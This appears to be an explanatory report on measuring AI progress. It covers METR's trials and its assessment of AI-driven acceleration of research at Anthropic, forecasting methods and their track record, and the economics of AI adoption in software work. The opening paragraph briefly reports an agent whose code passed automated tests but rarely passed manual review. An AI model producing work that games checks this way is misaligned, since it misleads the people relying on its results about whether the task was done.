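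Agents can also fail in ways that an automatic score misses. In 2025, METR gave an AI agent a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A success rate, such as the 46% that OpenAI's agents achieved on two- to four-hour research tasks, also doesn't measure speed-up, because speed-up also depends on how long people spend choosing tasks, checking results and repairing failures.

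### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can measure a speed-up directly, because it compares the same kind of work with and without AI. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed that it was making them faster (METR, *June August 2025 progress report*, 2025).

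This trial is out of date as a measure of AI, since it used early-2025 tools in one particular setting. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. The developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a survey would have recorded a speedup.

By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that newer models do speed developers up. However, the experiment had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If those are the tasks that AI helps with most, the measured speedup will be too low. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on two others of equal length. The average saving is 24%, but if developers withhold the last two tasks, the measured saving is only 10%.

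Even a perfect trial of this kind would cover only single tasks. It couldn't show whether a company that finishes its coding sooner then has to wait for chips, or whether easier coding leads researchers to try better ideas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct approach is to measure the pace of a whole company and then look for the causes of any change. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

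Anthropic gave METR much more information than outsiders usually see. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also saw how Anthropic attributed progress to particular staff, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR's staff met frequently with two researchers whom METR believes to be Anthropic's best informed on the subject. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

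METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

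The result depends partly on three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, not a lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that harder to argue.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so only a rise in its growth rate could have increased the pace. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute growth would have had to rise to almost 60-fold a year to increase the pace 1.9 times on its own. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures, where a change of that size would be hard to miss.

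Other causes are harder to rule out. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the jump in capability with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it interviewed the people involved and confirmed that they made the advances "without significant aid" from the AI models of the time.

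METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with 1.9 times with it, which means AI was making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain. It is based on METR's judgment of what remained after considering the other explanations, not on an experiment.

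Outsiders can't check most of that judgment. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still disclose its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

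KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Not taking payment makes METR's judgment more credible than a company's own estimate, but it is one team's judgment of one company, and the team's members disagreed.

METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and METR may have underrated causes other than AI. The estimate could be too low if the most recent increases in some growth rates continue, or if AI takes over more research tasks. AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

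Anthropic's compute and other inputs were also growing, so a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. METR's finding about bottlenecks is more relevant to that question. It saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months, so it considered further acceleration a significant risk. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

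Most of the speed-up still came from people using AI as an assistant. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's own estimates

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and concluded in a document published on 5 November that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research at the time.

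Anthropic's estimates then rose quickly. The system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and its own estimate of 1.9 to data from newer, unreleased models. The September automation index is consistent with the direction of METR's estimate, since the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26%, but it doesn't measure pace and so can't confirm the 1.9 figure.

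Whether the pace has doubled matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July sets a threshold that Anthropic crosses if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

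Anthropic made a different comparison in August. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, but would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI is speeding it up by a factor of only about 1.6. The choice of earlier period also matters. If Anthropic progressed faster for a sustained period before AI contributed much, the policy would require a higher pace than METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 suggests.

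McCandlish replied to the assessment on the day METR published it. In the post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions partly by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

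Anthropic answered the question about its policy within a week. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, not on how its current models have performed. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, although it was unsure. The statements are compatible because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also covers future models.

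Whether AI can fully automate AI research is a separate question from how much it speeds that research up. Amodei wrote in a 30 November essay, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

OpenAI has also released internal measurements, but they don't include a comparable estimate of its overall speed-up. The company credits automation with a smaller part of the recent fall in its models' perplexity, so METR's 80% shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

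### The missing numbers

Alan Chan and others proposed metrics for the automation of AI research in March 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues have added a list of data that would help to estimate the strength of the loop. The most useful item may be the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. If companies spend their money efficiently, then

gain in research effort per ECI point ≈ γ × S

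where S is that share, and γ measures how much a model that is one point better is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on AI agents at the higher value and all of it at the lower one.

No public data give the share of research compute spent on agents. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that spending on agents is rising fast, but not how high it is. If the share had started at 0.01%, it would still be only 1%.

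A company could also give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra compute, and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if the extra researchers were AI agents. Asking research managers would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If the answers were 5%, 40% and 80%, then compute would be the main constraint, and adding many automated researchers would help little until the company had more chips. These would still be self-reports, but managers decide how to divide the budget, so they have more reason than most to know which input is scarce.

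## Forecasting from measured progress, and checking the forecasts

Forecasters turn these measurements into predictions mainly by extending a measured trend, by using a model to convert projected drivers of progress into capabilities, or by asking people what they expect. Brundage cites older research which found that short-term technology forecasts had generally done better than long-term ones, and numerical forecasts better than verbal ones. He also cites a 2013 study by Nagy and others, which found that a simple exponential trend often describes progress surprisingly well across a wide range of technologies.

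Steady exponential growth is therefore a sensible first assumption, at least for the next year or two. Over longer periods, small errors in the growth rate compound. If time horizons double every four months and a forecaster assumes they double every five, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year, 3.5 after three and 8 after five.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing what caused it, which helps when companies keep their inputs secret. But they have to assume that the causes will keep having the same combined effect.

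Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend three years ahead, to October 2028, and got a score of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks, because the ends of the interval match the paper's formula only at that length. Thirty weeks therefore means about 5,000 hours of work, or 126 working weeks of 40 hours.

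The interval is also too narrow. It reflects the uncertainty in the slope (0.45 to 0.67 units a year) but not the chance that the pace will change or that the formula is wrong. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with time horizons of a few hours at most.

So far the forecast has been slightly low. At 13 ECI points a year, the record would have risen from 150 in August 2025 to about 164 in September 2026, but it reached 167.

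Small differences in the estimated rate of progress matter after a few years. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Forecasts based on these two rates would differ by 4.8 points after two years, about one doubling of the time horizon.

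Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Progress can therefore look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. A forecast that a model will score 180 on the ECI can still be checked, but the objection applies if the forecaster also claims that AI will have improved twice as much as it did last year.

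### Projecting the drivers

A forecast based on the drivers of progress can predict a slowdown before it appears in the scores. Suppose a chip shortage cuts the yearly growth of effective compute from 15-fold to sixfold. If the ECI was rising by 14 points a year, it would then rise by about 9.3 points a year (14 × ln 6/ln 15), and the time horizon would double about every six months instead of every four.

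In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* used this kind of reasoning to predict that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold a year for only two years before it reaches 100%. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but the forecast covers the period through the end of 2027.

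These forecasts fail when the model leaves out an important driver or combines the drivers wrongly. They also depend on very uncertain inputs, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which may be from twofold to tenfold a year. So forecasters often run the model thousands of times with different plausible values, which gives a spread of dates.

People tend to quote a single date from a spread of forecast dates without saying what it represents. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the most likely year from the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. If an event has a 25% chance of happening in 2028, 15% in 2029, 15% in 2030 and 45% later or never, the most likely year is 2028 but the median is 2030. The AI Futures Project also distinguishes both from the date the model gives when every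 parameter is set to its median, and from the forecasters' final view after they adjust for what the model leaves out.

Forecast dates are especially sensitive to assumptions about acceleration. Going from a 16-hour time horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the total is 28 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 21 months. With a 20% reduction each time, it is 16 months.

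This is partly why some forecasts moved so much in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* describes revisions by the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, among others. Zvi agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people were overreacting. He thought the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 was somewhat less than even, and said plans should also allow for it taking longer.

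### Asking people

Experts can weigh evidence that no formula includes and make forecasts where there is no data series to extend. This works only if they understand the question and think about the rate of change their answer implies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

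Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings. The end of the year is 8.4 months after 20 April, so the median expert's answer implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

This table shows the year-end time horizon that different doubling times imply, from each starting point:

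| Doubling time | From 1.5 hours on 20 April | From 3.1 hours on 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 months (implied by experts) | 3.4 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 89 days (METR's fit since 2024) | 11 hours | 20 hours |

A forecast's starting point matters about as much as its growth rate. The 1.5-hour figure was the best result METR had published, but a better model could already have existed. The 3.1-hour figure came from an unusually large jump. Starting from a line fitted to several records is safer than starting from the latest record.

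The experts' answers are also not very consistent with each other. At a doubling every seven months, a model's time horizon would grow from 3.4 to 8 hours by about September 2027, but the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to their own implied trend. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or answered each question without checking it against the other.

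When a survey asks for a date on the assumption that an event will happen, the answer has to be combined with the chance that it happens at all. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% later, around 2057.

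The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report on this panel after readers noticed a problem with a question that asked people to predict how the panel would later judge events. The answers to such a question don't necessarily show how likely people think the events are. For example, someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid should answer 30%, even if she thinks rapid progress is very unlikely.

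It may be more useful to ask experts what evidence would change their minds. METR (2025) reports forecasts of the chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast. Assuming AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. They would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long research tasks in METR's RE-Bench, because many already expected this by 2027.

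### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

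The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The experts score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters 0.95, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The institute called the Olympiad result "even more surprising" than another it had discussed. But one bad score doesn't prove much, because unlikely events sometimes happen, and a fair grade would need the whole set of questions.

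*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress on that year's benchmarks than occurred. In August, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Another forum user replied that the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reached 27 minutes, more than three doublings short. A third user pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August. The score had therefore risen about half as much as predicted. The 85% target was also near the limit that the benchmark's faulty problems may impose, so this miss is weaker evidence about the models than the time-horizon miss.

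The same scenario, *AI 2027*, may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. thezvi thinks METR's finding at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison depends on which number he uses, since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold but attributed only about 1.6-fold to AI itself.

Individual forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. If they had been right, 50% time horizons might have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. thezvi reports that, for 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, below METR's estimate for Anthropic. A sceptic who attacked "straight-lines-on-graphs" arguments in *Reactions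 to METR task length paper are insane* later added a note saying they seemed to have been wrong.

We can't use these cases to rank the methods, because there are too few of them and they are probably remembered for being surprising. They do suggest that forecasters should have a specific reason for predicting growth faster or slower than a steady exponential over a year or two.

### Naam's case against the charts

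A forecast that is right about benchmarks can still be wrong about how AI performs at work. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with records of how AI agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the real time horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The time horizons predicted from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

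METR had expected some gap, because the people it times are new to each project and an expert might be up to ten times as fast. Naam's gap is several times larger. A constant gap would delay the forecast progress without changing its growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's case against the forecast growth rates therefore depends on his other claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

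OpenAI's published success rates support him at 80% but much less at 50%. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the midpoints of the two groups, gives these rough time horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
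| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% values are far below the length of the shortest tasks in either group, so they depend heavily on the assumed curve. Even so, the pattern makes sense if agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at a fair number of short ones. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, but that may not hold for real work.

The records may also misstate how much the models have improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate the improvement. Success rates also vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could change the average even if the models stayed the same.

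In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic of one of his articles, who argued that METR's time horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth, and that extending these trends suggests very short timelines. Hanania cites Naam's article as a sign that such graphs can mislead. Naam accepts that the benchmarks show rapid growth but disputes that real work follows them. METR's assessment of Anthropic challenges his view more directly because it also used internal records, but its headline figure comes from Anthropic's benchmark index. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of that acceleration.

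METR has moved towards tasks that need judgment. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Naam makes a persuasive case that employers shouldn't treat a model's current benchmark time horizon as the length of job they can hand over to it. His evidence on growth covers only a few months at one company, and the result depends on the success rate, so it is too early to conclude that time horizons are growing much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

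### Back-testing a method

A back-test checks how well a forecasting method would have worked in the past. The analyst picks a past date, makes a forecast using only the data available by then, and compares it with what happened.

For example, METR's original estimate was that time horizons double every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, this predicts about 195 minutes by late November, while a four-month doubling time predicts about 255. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Measured in doublings, the errors are log₂(289/195), or 0.57, and log₂(289/255), or 0.18. The four-month forecast was closer, but starting from a different model might have reversed this, so the analyst should repeat the test from many dates and report all the results.

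It also helps to test a forecasting method from the dates when it is most likely to fail. Ho and colleagues extended their trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. This suggests that the method can still work after one important change in how developers build models, though it could fail after a larger one.

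Information about the future can leak into a back-test. An analyst who uses today's edition of an index is using old scores that later results have changed. Analysts who know that progress sped up in 2024 may also choose a method that would have predicted the speedup. The best protection is to save the data and the forecast before the outcome is known. This is the only protection for expert judgment, since people can't forget what happened.

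### Stating a forecast so that it can be scored

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The existing trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because growth might have sped up. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

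Cotra named a measure, a date and a range, so others could check her forecast. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite she used. Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours covers her whole range, so we can't tell from it whether the result was near her 20th percentile or her 80th. METR's later tasks cover longer durations, but they would be a different test from the one she had in mind.

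OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 was harder to check. The company declared that September that it had reached the goal, "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate, so a sceptic could accept all of OpenAI's data and still dispute that it reached the goal. The company's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, needs a minimum success rate, a set of tasks and an outside judge.

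A forecast that others can score might read: "There is a 70% chance that, by 31 December 2027, METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least 16 hours for any model. If METR changes its tasks, the newest suite counts. If it stops publishing or calls the result unreliable, the forecast is void." The 70% is illustrative. The forecaster should also give probabilities for 8 and 32 hours, since a single threshold doesn't show the range of plausible outcomes.

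Over many forecasts, about 60% of outcomes should fall between the forecaster's 20th and 80th percentiles. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow. If most outcomes fall above the median, the forecaster consistently expects too little progress and should raise the next forecast.

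## Getting from capabilities to social effects

A forecast that AI will complete 16-hour tasks by a certain date isn't enough to predict how many people will work differently because of AI. The model has to do the tasks a job involves reliably and at a lower total cost than a person. Employers then have to fit it into jobs that mix many tasks, and wages, prices and institutions respond to the change.

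A large capability can have a small effect because these steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do 60% of the tasks in an industry and is cheaper than a person on half of those. Firms that do 30% of the industry's work have adopted it, and it saves them 40% of the labour wherever they use it. The industry then saves 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 3.6%, of its labour. If a better model could do 90% of the tasks and the other figures stayed the same, the saving would be only 5.4%.

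Brundage argued in 2015 that a model of AI progress meant to predict effects on work would need to cover the demand for AI as well as the supply, the difficulty of combining several abilities, worst-case performance, and the human effort that each use requires. All of these still matter, but the kind of human effort has changed. Brundage was thinking of experts who adapt a system to each new field. General-purpose models need less adaptation, and much of the effort now goes into checking their output.

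### When AI is worth using

Suppose a person does a task for $240. An AI attempt costs $20 and a check of the result costs $60. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task. These numbers are invented too. With a success rate of *p*, the average cost of using AI is

20 + 60 + (1 − *p*) × 240

This is less than $240 only if *p* is above 80/240, or 33%. The average cost is $200 at 50% success and $128 at 80%. Even a model that never failed would cost $80 a task if the employer kept paying for the check.

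Some kinds of work take much longer to check than others. A program can test a calculation in seconds, but a lawyer may need hours to check a contract.

| Cost of the check | Success rate needed | Saving at 40% success | Saving at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 13% | $66 | $162 |
| $60 | 33% | $16 | $112 |
| $120 | 58% | −$44 | $52 |
| $180 | 83% | −$104 | −$8 |

If the check costs $180, doubling a model's success rate from 40% to 80% would be a huge gain on a benchmark but would still give the employer no reason to use the model. A slightly better model, at 85%, would be worth using. Adoption can therefore lag far behind capability and then start suddenly.

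Cheaper checking helps more here than cheaper AI. With a $60 check, cutting the price of an attempt from $20 to $2 lowers the success rate needed from 33% to 26%. Keeping the attempt at $20 and halving the cost of the check to $30 lowers it to 21%.

Whether a model is worth using also depends on wages. The general condition for adoption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) is that a machine must produce more per dollar than a person does at the same task. If wages were half as high, the person would cost $120 and the check $30, while the AI attempt would still cost $20. The success rate needed would rise from 33% to 42%, so the same model might be worth using in a high-wage country but not in a low-wage one.

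The formula assumes that the employer can't tell in advance which tasks the model will fail. But models tend to consistently succeed on some tasks and fail on others. An employer who knew which half of the tasks suited the model would give it only those, and the average cost at 50% success would fall from $200 to $160. Learning which tasks suit a model takes practice, so its benefit may keep growing long after a firm buys it.

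The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. Brundage warned that a system might do better than people in almost all cases but fail catastrophically in the rest, in ways that a person never would, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would avoid it. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time and the reviewer misses one failure in 20. One task in 100 then goes out wrong. If each such mistake costs the employer $5,000, it adds $50 to the average cost of a task and wipes out more than 40% of the saving. At $12,000 a mistake, there is no saving left. (People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would include theirs.)

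### Jobs are bundles of tasks

Brundage borrowed the economist David Autor's idea that jobs bundle services together. A waiter, for example, brings food and chats with customers. A machine that only carries plates doesn't replace the waiter, because the restaurant can't hire someone just to chat. General-purpose models have made it easier to combine abilities in one system, at least for work on a computer, but most jobs still include some tasks that a person has to do.

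Jones calculates how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. The model is about research, but its logic applies to other work whose parts depend on each other. The model combines the tasks using an average dominated by the weakest ones. The main example uses the harmonic mean, which for 1 and 1,000 is only about 2. At the start, people account for two-thirds of the research budget and machines for the rest.

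Now suppose that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they do. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of

1/(⅔ × *h*)²

where *h* is the share of today's human tasks that people still do.

| Share of today's human tasks that people still do | Increase in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25× |
| 75% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 10% | 225× |

The share is squared because automation helps in two ways. The automated tasks stop delaying the others, and the money once spent on them pays for more people on the remaining tasks.

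These are upper limits, since no machine is infinitely good. Jones also takes the strength of the bottlenecks from research on how people's contributions combine, but machines' contributions may combine with people's differently. Even so, the table is a reason for caution about benchmarks, because a model that gets much better at what it already does may change a job less than one that becomes merely adequate at a new task.

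### What happened when programmers used AI

Software is a good place to test these ideas because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging.

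Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The number rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The company was unusually favourable to AI use, with no limits on what developers could spend on it.

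The extra work was mostly substantive. The typical pull request got larger, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. But the gain was concentrated in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with an estimated 12% in older ones, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped by giving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

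In terms of the $240 task, the company made the check cheaper and accepted a risk that more failures would get through. He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient, and none of these measures would catch a fault that appears a year later.

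Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, also rose steeply, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That comes to roughly $19 per pull request, more than ten times as much as before but probably still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

The company counted pull requests, which aren't yet products that anyone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. This avoids comparing adopters with developers who were also using AI undetected, but other changes over that year could be mistaken for effects of AI. They found that the two groups had similar trends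 before adoption, which makes this less worrying.

The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developer produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3× |

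Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If AI's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI output to human effort rises by only about 0.25%. The harmonic mean in Jones's example corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so bottlenecks in software look even tighter than those in the table of research progress. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer's advice to look at where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

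The last bottleneck is demand. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A forecast of software use based on lines of code would have been far too high. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could be. Still, it supports Brundage's complaint that researchers study the supply of AI and neglect the demand.

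### Adoption, productivity and employment

Adoption statistics depend heavily on the question asked. Margondai and colleagues cite a US survey in which 39.4% of adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the figure for personal computers three years after their introduction. They also cite a late 2025 Pew survey in which only 21% of workers said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead, and an unweighted share of firms counts a corner shop as much as a bank.

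None of these percentages measures how much people use AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output kept growing long after developers had adopted the tools, and it grew most among the heaviest users (though more productive people may use AI more). A chart of the share of developers who had adopted the tools would not have shown much of this change.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI tools were much weaker for much of that period, so these answers are a poor guide to what current models can do. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies about 0.6% fewer jobs if productivity means output per worker. Firm data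 also miss benefits to consumers. In another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people said how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and their answers implied a benefit well above what AI companies earn from them.

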